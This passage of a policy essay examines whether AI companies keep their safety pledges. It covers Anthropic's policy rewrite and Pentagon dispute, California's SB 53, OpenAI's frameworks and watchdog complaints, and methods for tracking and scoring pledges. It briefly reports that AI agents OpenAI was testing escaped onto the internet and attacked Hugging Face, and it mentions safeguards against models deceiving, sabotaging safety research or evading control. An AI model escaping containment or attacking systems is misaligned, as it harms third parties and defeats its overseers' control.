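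The public reaction to Anthropic's rewrite gives only limited support to this. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Yet some employees who spoke publicly defended the change. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination. His explanation closely resembles the new-information excuse in the experiments, and it may well be sincere. Habryka also argued that the senior employees involved were less likely to leave in protest because they had helped draft the policy and had become very wealthy.

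Employees' public statements are a biased sample, because those who are unhappy with their employer have good reasons to keep quiet. Resignations are more informative, since employees give something up by leaving, but a simple count can mislead because researchers change jobs often, sometimes for better offers. A resignation is much stronger evidence if the person names the broken pledge, or if departures from the safety team rise well above their usual rate while departures from other teams don't.

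**Investors** can withhold money, and those with board seats may learn of a breach before the public does. But most invest to make a profit, and a promise to delay a product works against that. They might punish a breach that risked a lawsuit or drove away key staff, but they could equally press a company to abandon an expensive pledge. It seems sensible to count investors as a deterrent only for pledges that also protect the business, such as promises to guard model weights.

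**Governments** can impose larger losses than most other audiences because they can demand information, refuse contracts, pass new rules and, where a pledge has legal force, seek penalties. But their interest in a pledge can change with an election or a new minister, and a government may want a company to drop a restriction.

**The press** can't withdraw much itself, but it can tell every other audience about a breach. Coverage of Anthropic's rewrite came quickly, and Mowshowitz found that almost all mainstream reports presented it as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. He cited a Wall Street Journal headline with the words "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". The change was easy to report because Anthropic published both the old and the new text. A skipped test or a quietly weakened filter would be much harder to report without a source inside the company.

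The rewrite was therefore almost certain to be detected, but the size of the penalty is still unclear. Much of the visible damage was to the company's credibility among people who follow AI safety closely. Mowshowitz wrote that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". Lost credibility hurts a company that wants rivals and governments to believe its next pledge, but the harm is hard to measure, and a company under commercial pressure may give it little weight.

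### When a government punishes a company for keeping a line

In a dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic was punished after it refused to give way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events as the appeals court described them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

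On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The losses could extend well beyond the department's own contracts. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* (2026) reported that lawyers at Blank Rome had advised defense contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely.

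Anthropic challenged the decision in court. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with one by a federal court in Northern California on a parallel designation. The two rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s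 Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's position is not hard to understand, since a military that depends on a supplier's software has reason to worry about restrictions it doesn't control. But from the company's side, the designation raised the cost of keeping its word. The condition for breaking a pledge therefore needs another term:

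**gain from breaking it + penalty for keeping it > chance of detection × penalty for breaking it**

In the invented example, press coverage made the expected penalty for breaking the pledge $135 million, more than the $100 million gain. If a government would also impose a $50 million loss on the company for keeping the pledge, the total benefit of breaking it rises to $150 million, and the company does better by breaking it.

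Anthropic kept its limits anyway, in the same month it rewrote its safety policy. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes refuse a powerful customer's demands even when doing so harms it considerably. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for this, and saw more hope in a company taking a stand now than in a promise to take one later. The military limits were also already in force and easy to state, whereas the earlier pause commitments depended on future tests and on the company's own judgment of its safeguards. A single case can't show which of these differences mattered. Other companies may respond by leaving such limits out of their contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

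## Checking whether the pledge has legal force

A court can penalize a company for breaking a pledge even if its customers and staff don't mind. Most safety pledges start out voluntary, but some acquire legal force later. The company may sign an agreement with a government, or a legislature may order companies to follow the policies they publish. Laws against misleading the public may also apply, including those passed long before AI was a concern.

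### Coalition agreements

The closest political counterpart is the coalition agreement, in which parties that plan to govern together write down what the government will do. Courts don't normally enforce these agreements, but if one party blocks an agreed measure, the other can withhold its votes on something else or leave the government.

In a 2001 study of Dutch governments, Robert Thomson found that a pledge was more likely to become policy if the coalition agreement supported it. The Austrian and German figures mentioned earlier give a rough idea of how large the difference could be. Counting partial cases, Austrian agreements included 51% of the governing parties' pledges, and the parties fulfilled 55% overall. Suppose they fulfilled the included pledges at the German rate of about 80%:

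- **Included pledges fulfilled:** 51% × 80% = 41% of all pledges
- **Other pledges fulfilled:** 55% − 41% = 14% of all pledges
- **Rate for the other pledges:** 14 ÷ 49 = 29%

This calculation combines figures from two countries, so it is only an illustration. Even if the real gap were that wide, writing the pledges down wouldn't explain all of it, because parties leave out pledges that a partner rejects, and many of those would have failed anyway.

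A coalition agreement also has force because the partner party helped write it, watches what the government does and can retaliate quickly. A safety pledge has similar protection if the company negotiated it with someone who wants it kept. Under California's AI safety law, by contrast, the company writes its pledge alone and the state enforces it.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

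A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model may pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The words "comply with" give the company's own framework legal force. But the legislature left most of the framework's substance to the company, so a company that accurately describes a weak safeguard may have to provide only that safeguard.

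A large developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results, when it releases a new frontier model. It may include these in a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a release.

SB 53 lets a company amend its framework, but the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could perhaps weaken a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 10 March and publish the change at the end of the month. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, but the 30-day period makes it harder for outsiders to know which rules applied when a model was released.

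The penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

In the invented example above, a company gained $100 million by skipping a round of tests. A single $1 million penalty would offset only 1% of that gain, even if the state were certain to find out. The statute doesn't define how to count violations, so the total penalty would depend on whether a court counted, for example, each model or each skipped test as one violation.

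The law may do more to increase the chance that a breach is detected. It bars a developer from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for telling the attorney general that the developer has violated the law. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and the employees' reports from the state's public records law, so the state might learn of a breach that outsiders can't see.

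Many safety pledges fall outside the framework duty, which covers catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or a model evading control. The duty normally wouldn't cover a promise to watermark images, or a promise about a capable model trained with less computing than the threshold.

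SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so it might not help a company resisting a demand like the one the Pentagon made to Anthropic. Federal law could override it entirely. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a broad AI bill was before Congress in November 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

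### Similar laws elsewhere

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect at the start of 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

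The European Union also uses policies that companies write themselves. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, under which each company writes and implements a safety framework. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to impose them in August 2026.

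For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million. Skipping the tests in the invented example would then be unprofitable if the chance of receiving the full fine were above one in three. The size of the penalty depends heavily on which law covers the pledge.

### Three models without risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of violating SB 53 by not following its own rules. The first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The watchdog argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

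OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests hadn't shown this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

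In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project made its second accusation, that OpenAI had since released three models without assigning the risk tiers described in this document. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

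OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The wording of the newer document gives OpenAI a fairly good defense on the tiers themselves. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", much like the "as appropriate" in earlier pledges. It promised to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but did not expressly promise to include a tier. It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it is hard to argue that it broke a promise by not assigning one.

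The accusation is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. If it did so for these models, SB 53 seems to require it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its own framework. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so pointing to evaluations under that framework doesn't answer this part of the complaint. OpenAI could still answer by showing that it published an adequate summary under another heading.

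This case suggests that legal force doesn't make a vague promise much easier to test. A court would have to decide what "practicable" and "details" mean, just as a coder would. But a court, unlike a coder, can order the company to produce its internal records.

### What the state did next

California acted against OpenAI that autumn, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* that it had subpoenaed OpenAI about such incidents and was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law.

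On 16 November the state sued. The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The lawsuit therefore isn't a ruling on the missing tiers, or even a clear sign that the state agrees with the Midas Project about them.

The suit is still relevant to safety pledges because the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing "to comply with its own internal policies". If the state wins on this point, a company could face penalties for misleading safety assurances even where no AI law requires those assurances. According to Barmann, OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI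 lab has identified.

The dispute also shows that a subpoena doesn't guarantee access to information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents and answering subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if they are accurate, even the state may struggle to establish whether a company has kept a promise about its internal testing.

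Private groups are trying something similar. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law after a series of incidents involving AI agents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order. If courts allow such suits, enforcement will depend less on the attorney general's priorities, because others could also sue.

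### An agreement with a deadline

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is closer to a coalition agreement, because the state negotiated the terms. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the attorney general could object. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations", which produced concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

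The agreement left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the new for-profit company. It also required the foundation, within a year, to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, says this was about six weeks before the deadline.

By the standards of election research, OpenAI fully kept this pledge. The critics judged that it had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". After the appointment, two of the foundation's 11 directors serve only the foundation, up from one. The other nine also sit on the company's board, and the critics argue that they have a conflict between the foundation's mission and investors' interests.

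This criticism may be right, but it applies at least as much to the agreement as to OpenAI's compliance. The state could have asked for a majority of independent directors, but it accepted one more. When officials write a precise term, they should expect the company to meet it and perhaps do nothing further.

It is also unclear how much the agreement influenced the appointment. The critics suggest that OpenAI was responding to the uproar over its safety practices after the Hugging Face attack. Both could be true. The agreement required the foundation to choose somebody by October, and public criticism may have affected whom it chose and when.

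Another term, which has no number or date, is harder for outsiders to judge. It required the foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The critics question whether the foundation has done so, pointing out that OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams, but "properly" leaves room for disagreement. Both terms had the same parties and enforcer, so the difference in how easily they can be judged comes mainly from the wording.

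### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

SB 53 could discourage ambitious promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are". If companies face penalties for breaking their rules but not for choosing easy ones, they have a reason to choose easy ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar argument about shallow treaties.

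The two OpenAI documents allow a partial test. In the table below, the first column describes the voluntary policy and the second describes the policy OpenAI wrote for regulators.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sets out OpenAI's own approach, including practices beyond what the law requires | Meets "baseline legal requirements" |
| Models covered | Doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold | Models that fall under California's or the EU's definition |
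| Loss of control | No assessment, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, mostly described as exploratory |
| When OpenAI must hold back | Needs safeguards before deployment at "High" and during development at "Critical" | Won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |

The regulatory document adds two risks that the voluntary framework doesn't cover, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also contains an explicit promise of self-restraint that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, using what it calls a "holistic judgment", and the promise covers only deployment. The voluntary framework is stronger on that last point because it requires safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models, but it has less legal force.

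The law does cover the voluntary framework in part. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But it would be hard to use this rule against a company that sincerely made a promise and later abandoned it. OpenAI also refers readers of the regulatory document to the voluntary one for details of how it decides on deployment, so a court might not separate the two as neatly as the table does.

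OpenAI published the regulatory document three months after the Midas Project's first accusation, which was based on the Preparedness Framework. The timing fits a wish to keep its more ambitious promises away from enforcement. But OpenAI also had another reason to publish the document, which serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. It attributed the change to competition and the old policy's bad incentives, though the timing might suggest that the law was the cause. Under the old policy, reaching a danger threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to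 declare that it had reached one. Because its legal duties were in a separate document, Anthropic also had less reason to weaken the voluntary policy out of fear of penalties.

The same rewrite committed Anthropic to publishing more in another respect. Williams and Freund say the content of its new Risk Reports is broadly consistent with the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires. The law lets companies submit those reports to the state confidentially, but Anthropic promised to publish its Risk Reports. This suggests that legal exposure doesn't mainly make companies secretive, although publishing a report may take little extra work once a company has to prepare a similar one for the state.

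Companies may also support stronger enforcement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also called for independent audits and shutdown controls (*OpenAI Report Card*). Audits would address one of the law's main weaknesses by having someone other than the company judge whether it had followed its framework. OpenAI made the request while under heavy criticism, so it is only modest evidence that the company would welcome such a law when under less pressure.

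Two companies are too few to show how enforcement affects what the industry promises. The evidence so far fits better with companies dividing their promises between documents than with companies simply publishing less. A reader should therefore check which document contains a pledge before assuming it has legal force. If the pledge appears only in a voluntary policy, SB 53's duty to comply probably doesn't cover it, even if the company also has a framework that the law covers.

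## Tracking pledges and reading the AI companies' scores

Once readers know which document contains a pledge, they can record its wording and track whether the company keeps it. Journalists and political scientists already do this for election promises, and their methods transfer fairly well to companies, with a few additions.

### How political trackers work

PolitiFact's *The Obameter* defines a promise as "a guarantee of prospective action that is verifiable". For Trump's second term, PolitiFact considered only promises that Trump himself made during the campaign, in a speech, interview, rally or social media post (Jacobson, *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump’s promises*, 2025).

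PolitiFact closes its list of promises at the election. In the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025), Jacobson said that PolitiFact left out Trump's plans for Greenland and the Panama Canal because he first raised them after winning. This rule stops a president from improving the score by making easy promises later, but it also means the list can go out of date. Biden's list had many promises about COVID-19 and none about inflation, which was not a serious problem when he campaigned.

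During a president's term, PolitiFact rates unfinished promises "In the Works" or "Stalled". When the term ends, it re-rates each one as "Promise Kept", "Compromise" or "Promise Broken". A compromise delivers substantially less than the president promised but still achieves something significant toward the same goal. If Congress blocks a promise, PolitiFact rates it broken, because its journalists found it impossible to judge how hard a politician had tried.

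The person who researches a rating should not decide it alone. In *Principles of PolitiFact*, Adair (2013) explains that the writer of a fact-check recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides it. PolitiFact publishes its sources, labels its corrections, and reconvenes the panel if it finds a significant mistake. Adair describes the panel for fact-checks, not specifically for promises, but the procedure would suit both.

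Canada's Polimeter, run by political scientists at Université Laval in Quebec and their partners, has tracked promises since 2013. Its definition of a promise, set out in Policy Options (2025), is close to the one Thomson and colleagues use. "Make life more affordable for families" does not count as a promise unless the party adds that it will do so by reducing income taxes. The team rates each promise as fulfilled, partially fulfilled, in progress, pending or broken, and supports the rating with a quotation from a law, press release or other credible source, as described in Université Laval's *The Legault Polimeter 2.0* (2023).

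PolitiFact follows 75 of Trump's second-term promises, while the Polimeter follows 440 made by Mark Carney's Liberals in 2025. Université Laval's *Carney Polimeter* (2026) lists 28 of these as fulfilled, 14 as partially fulfilled, 113 as in progress, 273 as pending and 12 as broken after the Carney government's first year. A long list takes more work, but it leaves less room to pick promises that make a government look good or bad. Companies' safety frameworks are short enough for a tracker to include every pledge in them.

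Trackers have also learned to be careful about missing evidence. PolitiFact's *New Obameter category* describes how the site fell behind on its research and left 304 of Obama's promises labeled "No Action". A news report then said Obama had not acted on more than 300 promises. PolitiFact knew this was wrong and changed the label to "Not Yet Rated".

For the same reason, Urban and Feldman recommend a "No Evidence" verdict in *The Future of Promise Tracking*, a 2017 guide based partly on running a British tracker called GovTracker. They would call a promise broken only if the government confirms that it has dropped the promise or acts against it. In September 2017, the Labour Party declared that the Conservatives had broken their promise of a general cap on energy prices. A week later, the prime minister announced a bill to introduce one.

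### What company pledges need

An election fixes the text of a party's promises and sets a date by which the government must answer for them. Company pledges often have neither a fixed text nor a set date, so whoever keeps the tracker has to supply both. The first step is to save a copy of the document, with its date and version number, on the day the pledge is listed. If the company gave no deadline, the tracker needs its own review date, such as one year after the pledge.

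For every later revision, the tracker should also record the old wording, the new wording, the date and the company's reason. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, set a good example when it updated its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published both versions of the review with a description of the differences.

Trackers of company pledges need an "amended" verdict, which trackers of political promises rarely need. Urban and Feldman discuss a similar case, in which a government promises to halve child poverty and then changes the definition of poverty. They advise judging the promise by the original definition and, if there is time, tracking the new one separately. For a company, this means marking the old pledge "amended" if the company weakened or withdrew it before the deadline, and opening a new entry for whatever replaced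 it. If the company missed the deadline and then rewrote the pledge, the verdict should be "broken".

Some pledges could be tested, but only with evidence held inside the company. A tracker should mark these "cannot be checked" rather than "pending", because the evidence may never become public. The table shows how a few pledges might look in such a tracker.

| Pledge | Due | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
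| OpenAI's foundation adds a director who is not on the company's board | October 2026 | Kept | It appointed one in September 2026 |
| Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance | With each report | Amended | The July 2026 text says at least 200 employees |
| Z.ai publishes a safety framework | Early 2025 | Broken | It had published none by June 2026 |
| Adobe protects the weights of its unreleased models | No date | Cannot be checked | Researchers found no public evidence by the end of 2024 |

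Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a framework by a certain date and didn't, which is enough to call the pledge broken. Urban and Feldman's rule would suggest "No Evidence" because Z.ai may still publish one, but that rule works for promises with no deadline. The Midas Project's allegation about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, however, belongs in the record as an allegation, alongside OpenAI's reply.

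A company's overall rate depends on how amended and uncheckable pledges are counted. Suppose 20 of its pledges have reached their deadline or review date. It kept 12, broke 2 and amended 3, and nobody can check the other 3. The company could claim to have kept 86% (12 of 14) by leaving out the amended and uncheckable pledges. Counting amended pledges as failures gives 71% (12 of 17), and adding the uncheckable ones to the total gives 60% (12 of 20). The 71% seems the most informative, but a tracker should publish all four counts so that readers can calculate the rate they prefer.

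Trackers also need different sourcing rules for companies than for governments. Urban and Feldman put official sources first and used them for 75% of GovTracker's verdicts. Official sources in Britain include an independent statistics office and the text of laws. A company's website is closer to a politician's press release. It can prove that a report or a bug bounty exists, but it is weak evidence that staff ran a test properly. For claims like that, court records and reports by outside evaluators should rank higher.

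Tracking pledges is manageable work. GovTracker's two researchers spent two or three days each quarter updating 256 promises, and also followed major announcements as they happened. Most AI companies have made far fewer promises than that.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers bounties for reporting flaws, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents showing that it satisfied it, and 0 otherwise. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

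The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
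| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices.

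The signing date itself may not matter much. The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and they average 74%. Inflection, which signed in July but wasn't a member, scored 37%, like several of the later signatories. The main divide seems to be between the largest developers of advanced models and everyone else. This fits the finding that experienced parties keep more of their promises, but large companies also have more staff to write the public documents that the researchers scored.

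The indicators were difficult to apply even though they were written down. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Companies received about half of the available points, so two people scoring at random in the same proportion would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. It is well below the 93% that election researchers reached when judging outcomes, although those researchers shared evidence and used different categories. The full group of authors discussed each disagreement and settled on a score.

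The companies judge their own records more generously than Wang and colleagues do. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Anthropic more usefully published a page listing every commitment it had made and what it had done about each. The researchers recommend that companies publish something similar, perhaps six months after making a commitment.

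### Two figures for model weights

The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which mostly builds software on other companies' models. The researchers gave Palantir all three points because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect.

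- **With Palantir's three points:** 11 ÷ 48 = 22.9%
- **Without them:** 8 ÷ 48 = 16.7%
- **Leaving Palantir out altogether:** 8 ÷ 45 = 17.8%

The 22.9% figure is therefore correct for the final scores in the paper's tables. The 17% figure seems to come from an earlier version in which Palantir scored zero, because the abstract counts 11 companies at 0% while the tables show ten. But 17% or 18% better describes what companies disclosed, since Palantir's points don't reflect any disclosure. The published abstract by Wang and colleagues also gives the overall average as 52% instead of 53%, and Palantir's points may explain most of that difference too.

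A low score here doesn't prove poor security, because a company may withhold details that could help attackers. That is only a partial excuse, because some disclosure is evidently possible. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company that builds advanced models. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it has a program for detecting insider threats.

### Why 53% is not a fulfillment rate

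The companies' 53% measures something different from the 59% of pledges that governing parties at least partially fulfilled, so the two figures don't show that companies are slightly less reliable than politicians.

The first problem is that the 53% is closer to a measure of how much companies disclosed than of how well they kept their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they did, so a company could have kept the other seven in full without telling anyone and scored zero for them. Election researchers, by contrast, can usually find the law or budget that fulfills a pledge.

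Eight of the 16 companies also received full marks for watermarking without doing anything, because they had no models that produce sound or images. Removing those 32 points and Palantir's three from both the points earned and the points available lowers the average to 50% (221 of 445). Every company also received a point for belonging to a government-backed safety consortium, although membership doesn't prove that a company shared anything there.

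The scoring gives no partial credit either. Salesforce said it had run 19 red-teaming exercises internally and two with outsiders, but it scored zero for red-teaming because the researchers couldn't tell whether the internal exercises covered the risks named in the commitment or whether the external ones were organized and detailed enough. An election researcher with the same evidence might well have called this partial fulfillment. By contrast, Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the full point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

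The commitments also differ in weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and the reporting of flaws has two, so public reporting counts more than three times as much in the total. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49%.

Some of these problems raise the score and others lower it, so nobody can correct the 53% by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The score for the public reporting commitment comes closest to a fulfillment rate, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise. The average there was 64%, which would be a good result for a recent president, since recent presidents fully kept between 24% and 48% of their promises.

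Companies scored much higher on easy disclosures than on hard ones, which the average doesn't show. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Only five, or 31%, reported safety evaluations (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and only five published the results of adversarial testing. These figures don't necessarily show broken commitments, because companies were allowed to withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The commitments also applied only to new models above a certain level, and some of the smaller companies may not have released one. Still, the contrast suggests that companies are much more likely to publish information that helps them sell a model, such as its capabilities, than information that might count against it.

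Another way to fill the gaps is to ask the companies. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence on information sharing and on reporting by companies and outsiders. The two methods broadly agree, which makes the pattern more believable, though both relied on companies' own accounts.

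### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers more than pledges. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June 2026, and decided for themselves how to weight them. The institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

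| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organized to call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for instance, leads an organization that advocates AI regulation. A different panel might have given every company higher grades.

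The ranking seems more trustworthy than the grades. Four of the companies were also in the White House study, and the two sources rank them in the same order except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. But both methods give higher scores to companies that disclose more. All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that didn't. This is probably partly because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, and partly because answering raises the grade by giving reviewers something to credit.

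Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the cutoff for a C+ appears to be 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, so a company's grade could fall even if its conduct stayed the same.

Most importantly, the index grades how safe a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its pledges. A company that promised little and did only that would keep all its pledges and still get a failing grade. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers faulted it for weakening its pledge to pause. Its C+ is therefore no basis for estimating how likely it is to keep a particular promise.

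### Whether the Seoul signatories published frameworks

The index does help check one pledge, the Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by early 2025. Seven of the sixteen signatories appear in it. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai had none. It tells Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", so it is unclear whether Mistral had published a partial one.

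Five out of seven is 71%, a respectable rate for a pledge with a clear deadline, but three of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Of the four companies that still had to write one, two did (Meta and xAI). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same problem with treaties, where much of the good compliance record comes from those who had little to change.

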